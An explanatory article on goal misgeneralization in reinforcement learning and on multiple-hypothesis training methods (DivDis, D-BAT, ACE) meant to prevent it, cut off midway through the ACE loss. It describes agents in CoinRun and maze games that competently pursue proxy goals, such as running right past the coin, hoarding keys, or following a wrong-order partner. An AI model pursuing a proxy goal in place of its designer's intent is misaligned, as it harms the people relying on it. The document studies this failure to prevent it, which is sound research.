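# Training several candidate reward functions to prevent goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning

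## Two goals that earn the same reward in training

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a reinforcement learning agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal its designer did not intend. It can happen when the same behaviour achieves both the intended goal and another goal, called a proxy, throughout training, so that the agent's rewards fit both equally well. Ordinary training produces a single model, and the biases of the learning algorithm determine which goal it learns. Multiple-hypothesis training, one proposed remedy, instead fits several models to the same data, trains them to make different predictions on new inputs, and then selects one. Researchers developed the technique for image classifiers. Its extension to reinforcement learning is more recent, and the evidence for it comes mainly from one video game, CoinRun.

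### Learning to play CoinRun

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is just a number and is often zero. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns states into actions; in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it. One run from start to finish is an episode. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over an episode,

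$$V^R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A "goal" in this literature is simply a reward function, and Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define it that way.

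CoinRun is a platform game in the style of Mario. The agent starts at the left of a level, sees only the pixels on the screen, and has to get past lava and monsters to a coin. The agent's only reward comes from touching the coin. The episode ends if the agent hits an obstacle or reaches the thousandth time step. Levels are procedurally generated, which means a program creates each one with its own layout. An agent therefore cannot do well by memorising a route and has to learn how to run, jump and dodge in levels it has never seen.

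In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used the game to test which goal agents learn. They put the coin at the far right of every training level, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned identical reward. After training, they moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped the gaps and avoided the monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues think this competent kind of failure is more worrying than an agent falling into the lava, because an agent that is good at pursuing the wrong goal can steer itself into arbitrarily bad states.

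The reward function was correct throughout this experiment. The CoinRun agents behaved badly and scored badly on the same reward that had trained them, whereas under a faulty reward they would have scored well while behaving badly.

### A formal definition

Call the set of training levels $\mathcal{E}$ and the set of new levels $\mathcal{E}'$. Let $R$ be the true reward, $R'$ some other reward function, and $\pi^R$ a policy that maximises the expected reward under $R$. According to Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, an agent with policy $\pi$ undergoes goal misgeneralization if some $R'$ exists for which

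$$\text{in } \mathcal{E}:\quad \pi \approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ and } \ \pi \approx \pi^{R'},$$

$$\text{in } \mathcal{E}':\quad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \ \text{ but } \ \pi^{R} \not\approx \pi^{R'}.$$

In the training levels, a maximiser of the proxy and a maximiser of the true reward would act the same way, and the agent acts like both. In the new levels, the two maximisers would act differently, and the agent still acts like the proxy maximiser. In CoinRun, $R$ gives a reward of 1 when the agent first touches the coin, and $R'$ gives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the right end. When the coin is at the right end, both functions give their reward at the same moment, so adding any number of such levels would not distinguish them.

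Armstrong and colleagues attribute this formalism to Langosco and colleagues, whose definition actually compares two explanations of the agent's trajectories in the test levels. In one, the agent is pursuing some reward function. In the other, it is a "device", a policy that carries out its moves without optimising anything. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward and the goal-directed explanation is, on average, the more probable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls this definition semi-formal because it leaves "low reward" undefined. Armstrong and colleagues avoid that problem, but they do not specify how close two policies must be to count as approximately equal. Both definitions work for a coin that always sits at the right end, but the earlier one also covers cases where proxy and goal are only correlated in training, such as a maze game in which agents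 hoarded keys that were only useful for opening chests.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply a similar comparison to single levels. A level $\theta$ is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy there is also optimal for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_\pi V^{R'}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

Training in a non-distinguishing level can never penalise an agent for pursuing the proxy well. In a distinguishing level, the best way to pursue the proxy gives a poor result under the true goal. For example, the coin may sit on a ledge in the middle of the level while the agent runs past underneath. Their remedy has an adversary look for distinguishing levels and give them to the agent for training, which requires a reliable true reward in those levels. They acknowledge that other assumptions may be necessary if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing.

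Multiple-hypothesis training starts with two kinds of levels. In the labelled levels, the coin is always on the right and the agent receives the true reward. The agent may also explore unlabelled levels, where the coin is elsewhere, but it receives no reward there.

### The same ambiguity in classifiers

An image classifier, a network that learns to label pictures, runs into this problem whenever two features agree on every labelled example. Aligned AI, a company where Armstrong works, built an image set called HappyFaces to isolate it. Every labelled picture shows either a smiling face with the word HAPPY written across it or an unsmiling face with the word SAD. A classifier can get every label right by using either the expression or the word. Only the unlabelled pictures include mixed cases, such as a smiling face with the word SAD. The mix rate is the share of unlabelled pictures that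 are mixed.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call this a complete spurious correlation. The correlation between the two concepts is exactly 1 on the labelled distribution and below 1 on the new one. An incomplete spurious correlation leaves some labelled exceptions. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of images that pair land birds and water birds with land or water backgrounds, most water birds have water behind them, but a few do not. Many methods work by finding such exceptions and giving them more weight in training, which is impossible when the correlation is complete. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports that the earlier methods it examined could not improve on ordinary training when the spurious feature always matched the label. In CoinRun, the equivalent of a labelled exception is a rewarded level with the coin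 somewhere other than the right end. Langosco and colleagues found that misgeneralization became rarer as they added such levels.

Validating on held-out data does not help either. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, consider the set of all functions whose average loss on the training distribution is below a small $\varepsilon$. Any two functions in that set make nearly the same predictions on new data from the same distribution, so validation scores cannot distinguish them. In their real-world example, which uses chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier can score well by detecting drains but do badly on the patients who matter most, those who have not yet been treated.

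### Why training settles on the simpler feature

When two features predict the labels equally well, a network usually relies on one of them rather than a bit of both. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and swapping the photographs around had no effect on their output, although one of the four, when trained on the photographs alone, could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a small network trained by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces error. They counted a feature as simpler if separating the classes with it required a boundary with fewer straight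 pieces. The weights on the simplest feature grew, while those on the more complex one hardly moved. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) summarises the mechanism: the gradients towards the simpler boundary are consistently larger, and once the network relies on the simple feature, the gradients for the others shrink.

More data can sometimes overcome the bias. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) models a trained network as a compressor that minimises $L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$, where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model $p$, $N$ is the number of examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits needed per label because of the model's errors. A model that uses a complex feature has the lower total once $N is large enough that its better predictions save more bits than its longer description adds.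 But when the simple and complex features are completely correlated, they predict the labels equally well, so $D$ is the same for both, and by this formula the simpler model has the lower total at every $N$.

The bias depends partly on the network's design. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), changing the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit of a network) shifted the preference from one half of a similar digit-and-photograph collage to the other, though with enough training the networks drifted back to mostly simple features. Reversing the preference would not solve the problem, because the designer of HappyFaces might have wanted a model that reads the text, in which case the prominent lettering is the right feature to use. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues say only that moving right "appears to be easier" to learn than going to the coin, and they did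 not measure simplicity as Shah and colleagues did.

### Fit, disagree, select, act

Lee and colleagues explain the idea with an example in which every labelled cow stands on grass and every labelled camel on sand. They train one network with several output layers, or heads, each with its own prediction, and fit all the heads to the same labels. Fitting the labels alone achieves little because every head ends up with the same bias. Shah and colleagues found that even ensembles of separately trained networks all relied on the simplest feature. Training therefore also pushes the heads to make different predictions on unlabelled pictures, some of which show cows in the desert. One head can then learn to classify the animal and another the background. A person selects between them by labelling a picture on which their predictions differ, and a single picture of a cow in the desert can be enough.

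The fourth step is to train an agent, because a classifier makes predictions but doesn't act. In the CoinRun version, each head predicts whether a situation is rewarded, which makes it a candidate reward function. The agent then trains in the unlabelled levels on the reward that the selected head computes. Armstrong and colleagues report that an agent trained this way collected the coin more often than a standard agent did.

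The labels don't show which goal is intended, so that information has to come from two other sources. First, the unlabelled data must include cases where the concepts predict different labels. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that the methods performed worse as the concepts in the unlabelled data came closer to being completely correlated. Second, someone has to choose among the heads, which only helps if one of them has learned the intended goal. Two heads may well be too few. Langosco and colleagues point out that "go to the tall wall" fits the CoinRun training levels as well as "go right" does, although their further tests favoured "go right" as the description of what the agent was doing.

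### Where the reinforcement learning version came from

Stuart Armstrong outlined the CoinRun project online and credited the suggestion to Rohin Shah and Ramana Kumar, two other AI safety researchers. His motivating example was an agent that learns from videos of happy humans. One reward function that fits this data is to make and watch more such videos, and another is to make real humans happy. The agent can choose the second only if it has generated it as a possibility. CoinRun is a small version of the same problem, with two candidate rewards that are easy to name.

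The outline called for a method that would produce several simple reward functions, or several policies, from one set of data. They should be independent, in a sense the project still had to define, and ideally they would "span" the possibilities, so that any other reward function could be built from them. Armstrong planned parallel work on images. A classifier trained on huskies and lions would probably learn to tell white from brown, and he wanted the algorithm to use unlabelled pictures to find other classifiers too, such as ones that sort by landscape or by the animal itself.

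He also offered 50 dollars for the first relevant reference to existing work and 100 for the best. He excluded Bayesian methods that start with a list of reward functions and eliminate those that do not fit, which he considered trivially easy, and methods that are given "coin" and "right-hand side" as features. The design had to find both rewards from the game data alone. One reader proposed an ensemble of reward models, like those already used for learning from human preferences, but doubted it would be diverse enough, since a coin model and a right-wall model predict the same reward throughout training.

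This work began with images. Armstrong and his colleagues call their wider aim concept extrapolation, which means extending an AI's concepts sensibly to circumstances that differ from those in which it learned them, as explained in the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022). An early demonstration, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman's *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, re-creates an old and probably apocryphal story about a tank detector that had really learned to detect the weather. They trained an image classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and empty forests photographed on dark ones. It separated the training pictures perfectly by brightness, but failed on unlabelled pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked. Their algorithm then used those unlabelled pictures to find a second hypothesis, and the two images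 on which the hypotheses disagreed most were enough to show a person which one was tracking tanks. The demonstration illustrates the idea well but is thin evidence, since Leask and colleagues gave no error rates and left the details of how the algorithm works to a later paper.

In their 2023 paper on the CoinRun experiment, Armstrong and colleagues cited two earlier diversification methods for classifiers, including one by Lee and colleagues, and wrote that to their knowledge nobody had yet applied the approach to reinforcement learning.

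## Building levels in which goal and proxy coincide, then separate

A test for goal misgeneralization needs training levels in which the goal and proxy coincide and test levels in which they separate. Langosco and colleagues made four such pairs by modifying games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with procedurally generated levels that includes CoinRun. They trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then ran them in the altered levels with no further training.

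| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Get the coin | Move right | Coin at the right end, next to a wall | Coin in a random reachable place |
| Maze I | Reach the cheese | Go to the top right corner | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place |
| Maze II | Reach the line | Reach the yellow object | One yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem |
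| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests |

### What the agents did in the four games

In both CoinRun and Maze I, the goal is an object and the proxy is a position. The agent in Maze I, a mouse, made the same mistake as the CoinRun agents. It ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner.

In Maze II the objects appear in random places, so the agent can't rely on position and has to choose between two visual features. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 test runs, excluding those in which the only path to the gem crossed the red line. The training reward was equally consistent with "reach lines" and "reach yellow things", so going to the gem is a failure only if the designer meant lines.

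In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys and uses one up each time it opens a chest, but only opening chests earns reward. When chests are plentiful, an agent can do well by focusing on finding keys. In the test levels half the keys are useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key collecting may be easier to learn because keys turn up more often than rewards do. They plot the lower test reward but do not give a failure rate to compare with the 89% in Maze II.

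### How much variety prevents the failure

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and larger shares helped more. The failure was harder to reduce in Maze I. When they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the top right corner, the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

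The 2% figure is not a general threshold, because it was the smallest nonzero share tested and some other games need more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simple grid versions of the corner maze and of Keys and Chests, and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Agents trained on a fixed mix of levels kept pursuing the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In a third game, where the cheese lay on a dish in most training levels but away from it in the test, about 1% was enough.

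They explain why rare exceptions can fail by bounding the loss of a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. Suppose the return in every level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the levels are distinguishing. The policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its expected loss is at most $\alpha$. If training stops once a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, it can stop at this one whenever $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. This shows that misgeneralization is possible in that case, but not how likely it is.

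Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind independently repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, which Langosco and colleagues' agents lacked. They averaged their results over 10 training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin at the far right again ran to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin in the middle. When the team instead placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agents learned to collect coins placed anywhere in the level.

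This 20% is not comparable with the 2% in the earlier experiment, because the two teams moved the coin differently. Langosco and colleagues moved it in a few levels, sometimes a long way, while Rohin Shah's team moved it in most levels but never far from the end. Both changes gave the agent rewarded examples in which going to the coin differed from going to the end. Neither experiment shows how few such examples are enough.

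Later work has used the corner maze to test other remedies. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) kept the cheese within a corner region of size 1 to 10 in training, and combined the game's reward with a reward model trained on a language model's preferences.

### The actor and the critic learned different proxies

The agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiments use a network with two outputs: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimate to judge the actor's choices. In CoinRun, the actor and critic learned different proxies despite sharing a network.

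Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic appeared to have learned to assign high value to the end wall, which was beside every coin in training.

They then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's proxy, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, the agent kept moving right through the wall all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. So "move right" describes the actor better than "go to the wall", which describes the critic.

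Langosco and colleagues point out that a mismatch like this could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every state. Similarly, in multiple-hypothesis training, an agent may still fail to go for the coin when trained on a reward head that correctly rewards it, so experimenters need to test the agent's behaviour as well as the head's predictions.

### One colour channel, and different seeds

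Maze II seemed to show that agents generalize by colour in preference to shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this result much more closely, training over 1,000 agents and testing them on more than 10 million episodes. They first found a fault in the original levels. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this removed the red line entirely about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. In many tests, the agent could not have chosen the line because its input did not contain it. The red line also had a few yellow pixels on it.

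They built a simpler maze to remove these differences. It was always 5 × 5 squares with no dead ends, so the agent could reach one object without crossing the other. The new objects had pure colours and stayed visible after shrinking. Training took about 40 GPU minutes instead of 40 GPU hours, which made it practical to repeat the run 100 times with different random seeds, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels it sees.

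Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested 100 agents that had all learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seeds. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents went for the gem, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many went for the line, while others still chose the gem.

The agent's apparent preference for yellow over lines comes from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel alone, and training doesn't favour either one. If it uses the green channel, it can't see a red line against a black background but can see a yellow gem, so it goes to the gem.

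Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by training 100 more agents on black backgrounds. How strongly an agent preferred a green line to a red one accounted for about 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. This is good support for the explanation, but much of the variation remains unexplained. They also trained agents on a red line against black, where only one channel could be useful, and expected no such failure. Given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, these agents split roughly evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they do not know why.

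*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), a newer maze study, found the opposite preference. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, training some agents on two goals in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour, with crosses having the strongest influence and black the weakest. Goals from the first stage of training could also persist after the second. They trained only one agent for each training sequence, so their results cannot show how much any single preference would change on retraining. Still, it would be unwise to design a test that relies on agents favouring colour.

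### Checking that the correlation is complete

An agent can pursue the proxy in the test levels even when its training rewards were unambiguous. In Keys and Chests, the agent received a reward in training each time it opened a chest and nothing when it picked up a key, yet it hoarded keys in the test levels. A model trained to predict reward from the training data could tell keys from chests without any unlabelled levels.

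Rohin Shah and colleagues describe another example, a grid world where agents earn points for apples and lose them when monsters catch them. Shields protect against monsters but earn no points. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around and learned to focus on collecting shields. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

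Multiple-hypothesis training is meant for cases where the labels fit the goal and the proxy equally well, so its test levels need a stricter check. The simplest is to run both reward functions over the recorded training episodes and compare their outputs at every time step. Comparing only episode totals is not enough, because two functions can give equal totals while assigning reward at different times, and a head trained on individual time steps could learn the difference. If the outputs ever differ in the labelled levels, the goal and proxy are not perfectly correlated there, and a method that succeeds might have done so by finding the exceptions.

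The test levels also need checking, because moving the coin away from the right end does not necessarily separate the two goals. The agent may still run into the coin on its way there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a distinguishing level in a way that allows for a related problem, in which two routes to the proxy are equally good but only one passes the cheese. An agent pursuing the proxy may take that route by chance and look well trained.

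Some test levels may also be impossible to complete. Langosco and colleagues placed coins only where the agent could reach them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' test set included some unsolvable mazes, so they used agents trained only on distinguishing levels to show the highest return one could expect.

### Coins on the agent's path

Agents can often succeed by accident. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek placed an agent in the simplified maze with a yellow line and an invisible object, it stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. They therefore treated 80% as the score of an agent with a full preference for one object.

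Suppose three agents each play the same 100 CoinRun test levels once. In 60 levels the coin lies on the route to the right end, and in the other 40 it sits on a ledge off the route.

| Agent | Coins on the route (of 60) | Coins off the route (of 40) | Raw coin rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner: ignores coins and always reaches the end | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Part-time seeker: also fetches half of the coins on ledges | 60 | 20 | 80% |
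| Clumsy seeker: goes for every coin but dies first in 45% of levels | 33 | 22 | 55% |

The runner gets the coin in 60% of levels without pursuing it. That is a higher rate than the clumsy seeker's, although the clumsy seeker is the only one of the three agents that pursues the intended goal in every level. An experimenter who compared only coin rates would therefore pick the wrong agent.

For agents that survive as well as the runner, a correction is easy. Let $b$ be the runner's coin rate, $r$ the rate of the agent under test, and $q$ the share of off-route coins it collects. Then

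$$r=b+(1-b)\,q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{r-b}{1-b}.$$

With $b=0.6$, the runner scores 0 and the part-time seeker scores $0.2/0.4=0.5$, both correct. The clumsy seeker scores $-0.125$, but a share of coins can't be negative. The formula fails because this agent dies on the way to coins that the runner would have touched.

It is safer to find the off-route levels beforehand and report them separately. This requires a simple policy that ignores the coin. Both CoinRun teams got one by making the coin invisible to an agent trained with the coin at the end, which preserves the agent's jumping skills and usual route. A script that just runs right and jumps would take less work, but it would probably die sooner, pass fewer coins and set the baseline too low. Since a trained agent's actions are partly random, it should play each level several times before anyone classifies the coin as off-route.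 The coin rates that Armstrong and colleagues report for their method also need such a baseline.

The two teams' baseline results differ slightly. Rohin Shah and colleagues found that the standard agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin, so it probably collected coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues found that even agents that had never seen a displaced coin in training missed it somewhat less often than the invisible-coin baseline predicts. Perhaps the coin slightly influenced where their agents went. Either way, collecting the coin slightly more often than the baseline is poor evidence that an agent has learned the intended goal.

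### Telling a clumsy agent from one with the wrong goal

The clumsy seeker in the example has the right goal but too little skill. To recognise such an agent, an experimenter has to record how each episode ends, not only whether the agent got the coin. A CoinRun episode can end in four ways: the agent takes the coin, reaches the end without it, dies, or runs out of time. Only reaching the end without the coin suggests that the agent is pursuing the proxy. Langosco and colleagues counted agents that died or got stuck as failures of capability, and measured these failures in levels where the coin was typically at the end. That shows whether an agent can still play the game, but not whether it can make the detours needed to reach a coin placed elsewhere, so experimenters should count the four outcomes in the test levels too.

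The agent's score under the proxy is also useful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that their failing agents earned high proxy returns in the distinguishing levels, as expected of competent agents with the wrong goal. An agent that scores badly under both reward functions is more likely to be incompetent.

Rohin Shah and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent could also achieve the intended goal in the test setting. They provisionally take this to mean that a little extra training would make it do so. They illustrate the difference between incompetence and goal misgeneralization with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and has learned to follow an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is incompetence. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner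 that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, which is goal misgeneralization.

Langosco and colleagues tried to express the distinction mathematically, using their comparison of goal-directed and "device" explanations. They scripted paths through a 20 × 20 grid and calculated the probability that each came from a goal-directed agent. Paths to the wrong place scored 0.9999, the same as paths to the right place, while mostly random paths scored 0.0674. The formula worked as intended on these artificial paths, but it requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Counting outcomes is the practical option for a game like CoinRun.

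Speed can also measure skill if it is reported carefully. In the simplified maze, a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a random agent took about 96. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an agent that is fully capable in most levels but gets stuck in the rest could have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4. Reporting both the mean and the median would reveal that the agent gets stuck in some levels.

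### How many seeds

Testing one agent on 1,000 episodes measures that agent's behavior precisely, but shows very little about what the same training procedure would produce next time. Estimating that requires repeated training runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents shared their code, task and settings, but still developed different preferences.

If a fraction $f$ of training runs produces an agent with an unusual goal, the chance that $n$ independently seeded runs include no such agent is $(1-f)^n$. If one run in ten produces such an agent, ten runs will include none about 35% of the time, and thirty runs about 4% of the time. Of 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An experimenter would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case that occurs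 once in 500 runs.

Few groups would have the compute to do that in full CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues needed roughly 30 GPU hours per run. With fewer seeds, it helps to publish each agent's result and not just the average. An average coin rate of 50% could come from agents that all go for the coin half the time, or from equal numbers of coin-seekers and runners.

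## Losses that make classifier heads disagree

Three methods train the heads on the labelled and unlabelled data, each with a different loss (the number that training tries to reduce). Each loss assumes something different about how often the two concepts conflict in the unlabelled data. If that assumption is wrong, the loss can penalise heads that have learned exactly the right concepts.

All three methods have to fit the labels. Suppose there are $F$ heads and two possible labels, 0 and 1. Head $i$ gives label $y$ a probability $p_i(y\mid x)$ for image $x$. With $N_S$ labelled images, the loss on the labels is

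$$\mathcal{L}_S=\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{i=1}^{F}-\log p_i(y\mid x),$$

where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. A head that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 for that image, and a head that gives it 0.01 adds about 4.6. To make the heads differ, each method adds a penalty that it computes on $N_T$ unlabelled images.

### DivDis: independent predictions

DivDis (Diversify and Disambiguate), the method of Lee and colleagues, pushes the heads' predictions on unlabelled images towards statistical independence. Let $P_i(a)$ be the average probability that head $i$ gives to label $a$ over the unlabelled images, and let $P_{ij}(a,b)$ be the average of the product $p_i(a\mid x)\,p_j(b\mid x)$. The mutual information between heads $i$ and $j$ is

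$$I_{ij}=\sum_{a,b}P_{ij}(a,b)\,\log\frac{P_{ij}(a,b)}{P_i(a)\,P_j(b)}.$$

This is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. For two confident heads that predict both labels equally often, it reaches its maximum of $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), if they always agree or always predict opposite labels.

Lee and colleagues wanted to penalise a head that reverses every prediction of another head, because it still relies on the same features even though the two disagree completely. Making the heads' predictions independent is meant to prevent this.

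There is a cheap way to be independent, though. A head that predicts "0" for every unlabelled image has zero mutual information with any other head. DivDis therefore has an optional regulariser, which compares each head's overall label frequencies with a set of expected frequencies $q(a)$:

$$R_i=\sum_a P_i(a)\,\log\frac{P_i(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The experimenter chooses $q$, and the usual choice is the label frequencies in the labelled data. The full loss is

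$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DivDis}}=\mathcal{L}_S+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j}I_{ij}+\lambda_2\sum_i R_i,$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of the two penalties. At each training step, the program draws one batch of labelled images and one of unlabelled images, computes the loss and updates the whole network. This takes about twice as much time and memory as an ordinary step. On a simple two-dimensional problem, Lee and colleagues saw both heads learn much the same function at first, while the loss on the labels fell. The heads separated afterwards, as the mutual information came down.

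The regulariser can still allow a head that is uncertain about every unlabelled image. Because $P_i$ and $P_{ij}$ are averages of probabilities, a head that gives both labels a probability of 0.5 on every such image has zero mutual information with the others, and it also satisfies the regulariser if $q$ is balanced. Daniels and colleagues make the related criticism that nothing in the DivDis loss rewards confident predictions on unlabelled images.

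*Agree to Disagree* raises a different objection, that estimating mutual information takes all or a very large part of the unlabelled data. With two balanced labels, this is a small problem. If two confident heads are independent, a batch of 64 images will give an estimate of about 0.008 nats on average instead of zero. The objection is stronger when there are many classes, or when one label is so rare that most batches contain no examples of it.

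### D-BAT: one model contradicts another

D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), the method that *Agree to Disagree* introduced, uses separate networks and trains them one after another. Model 1 gets ordinary training on the labelled images and then stays fixed. Model 2 also learns the labels, but it pays a penalty for agreeing with model 1 on an unlabelled image:

$$A(x)=-\log\big[p_1(0\mid x)\,p_2(1\mid x)+p_1(1\mid x)\,p_2(0\mid x)\big].$$

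The expression in square brackets is the probability that the models would disagree if each drew a label at random from its own predicted probabilities. If model 1 is certain of label 0, $A(x)$ is simply $-\log p_2(1\mid x)$, the ordinary loss for an image whose label is 1. Model 2 thus trains on the opposite of whatever model 1 predicts. Its full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D-BAT}}=\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{(x,y)}-\log p_2(y\mid x)+\frac{\alpha}{N_T}\sum_{x}A(x),$$

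where $\alpha$ is the weight on disagreement. A third model would pay for its average agreement with both earlier ones. With more than two classes, the method picks one model's predicted class and treats all the others as a single alternative.

D-BAT tries to find the model that fits the labels but disagrees most with model 1 on the new data. That disagreement is a worst-case limit on model 1's error there, assuming that some model that fits the labels is also right about the new data.

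*Agree to Disagree* also proves that the method works in a simple case. Let every image have a colour $c$ and a shape $s$, each either 0 or 1, and let both equal the label $y$ in all the labelled images. Model 1 has learned to predict from the colour. The unlabelled images are of two kinds, $(c,s)=(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, in equal numbers. To disagree with model 1 on these, model 2 must predict 0 for the first kind and 1 for the second, which is $s$ in both cases. It must also predict $s$ on the labelled images, because $s=y$ there. Its predictions therefore depend only on the shape. The proof assumes that colour and shape conflict in every unlabelled image.

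Both models can be trained at once with the same penalty, but the D-BAT paper reports that this was unstable. The two models also tended to be more complex, and neither matched the simple solution that ordinary training finds. Losing that solution would matter because the simplest feature may be the intended one.

Daniels and colleagues point out that training in sequence works poorly unless model 1 strongly favours one concept. If both are about equally easy to learn, model 1 may settle on a boundary that uses a bit of each, and a model 2 trained to disagree with that mixture won't necessarily isolate either concept.

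### ACE: a chosen few disagreements

ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, trains all its heads together and applies its disagreement loss only to selected images. Daniels and colleagues assume that the heads' weak initial disagreements hint at where the concepts conflict, so the loss makes those disagreements more confident.

A disagreement group is a combination of predictions in which at least two heads differ. Two heads have two such groups, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. In general $F$ heads have $2^F-2$, so four heads already have 14. For a group $g=(g_1,\dots,g_F)$, the program calculates the probability that each unlabelled image belongs to it:

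$$P_g(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{F}p_i(g_i\mid x).$$

Suppose a picture shows a smiling face with the word SAD written across it, and label 1 means "happy". Early in training, head 1 might give "happy" a probability of 0.6 and head 2 might give it 0.4. The probability of group $(1,0)$ is then $0.6\times(1-0.4)=0.36$. If both heads instead gave "happy" a probability of 0.99, the probability of that group would be about 0.01.

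The experimenter also supplies a lower bound $\bar r_g$ on the share of unlabelled images in each group. The program takes the $k_g=\lfloor N_T\bar r_g\rfloor$ images with the highest $P_g$ (the brackets mean rounding down), and calls this set $T_g$. It then treats the group's labels as if they were the true labels of those images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACE}}=\mathcal{L}_S+\sum_g\frac{\lambda_g}{k_g}\sum_{x\in T_g}\sum_{i=1}^{F}-\log p_i(g_i\mid x),$$

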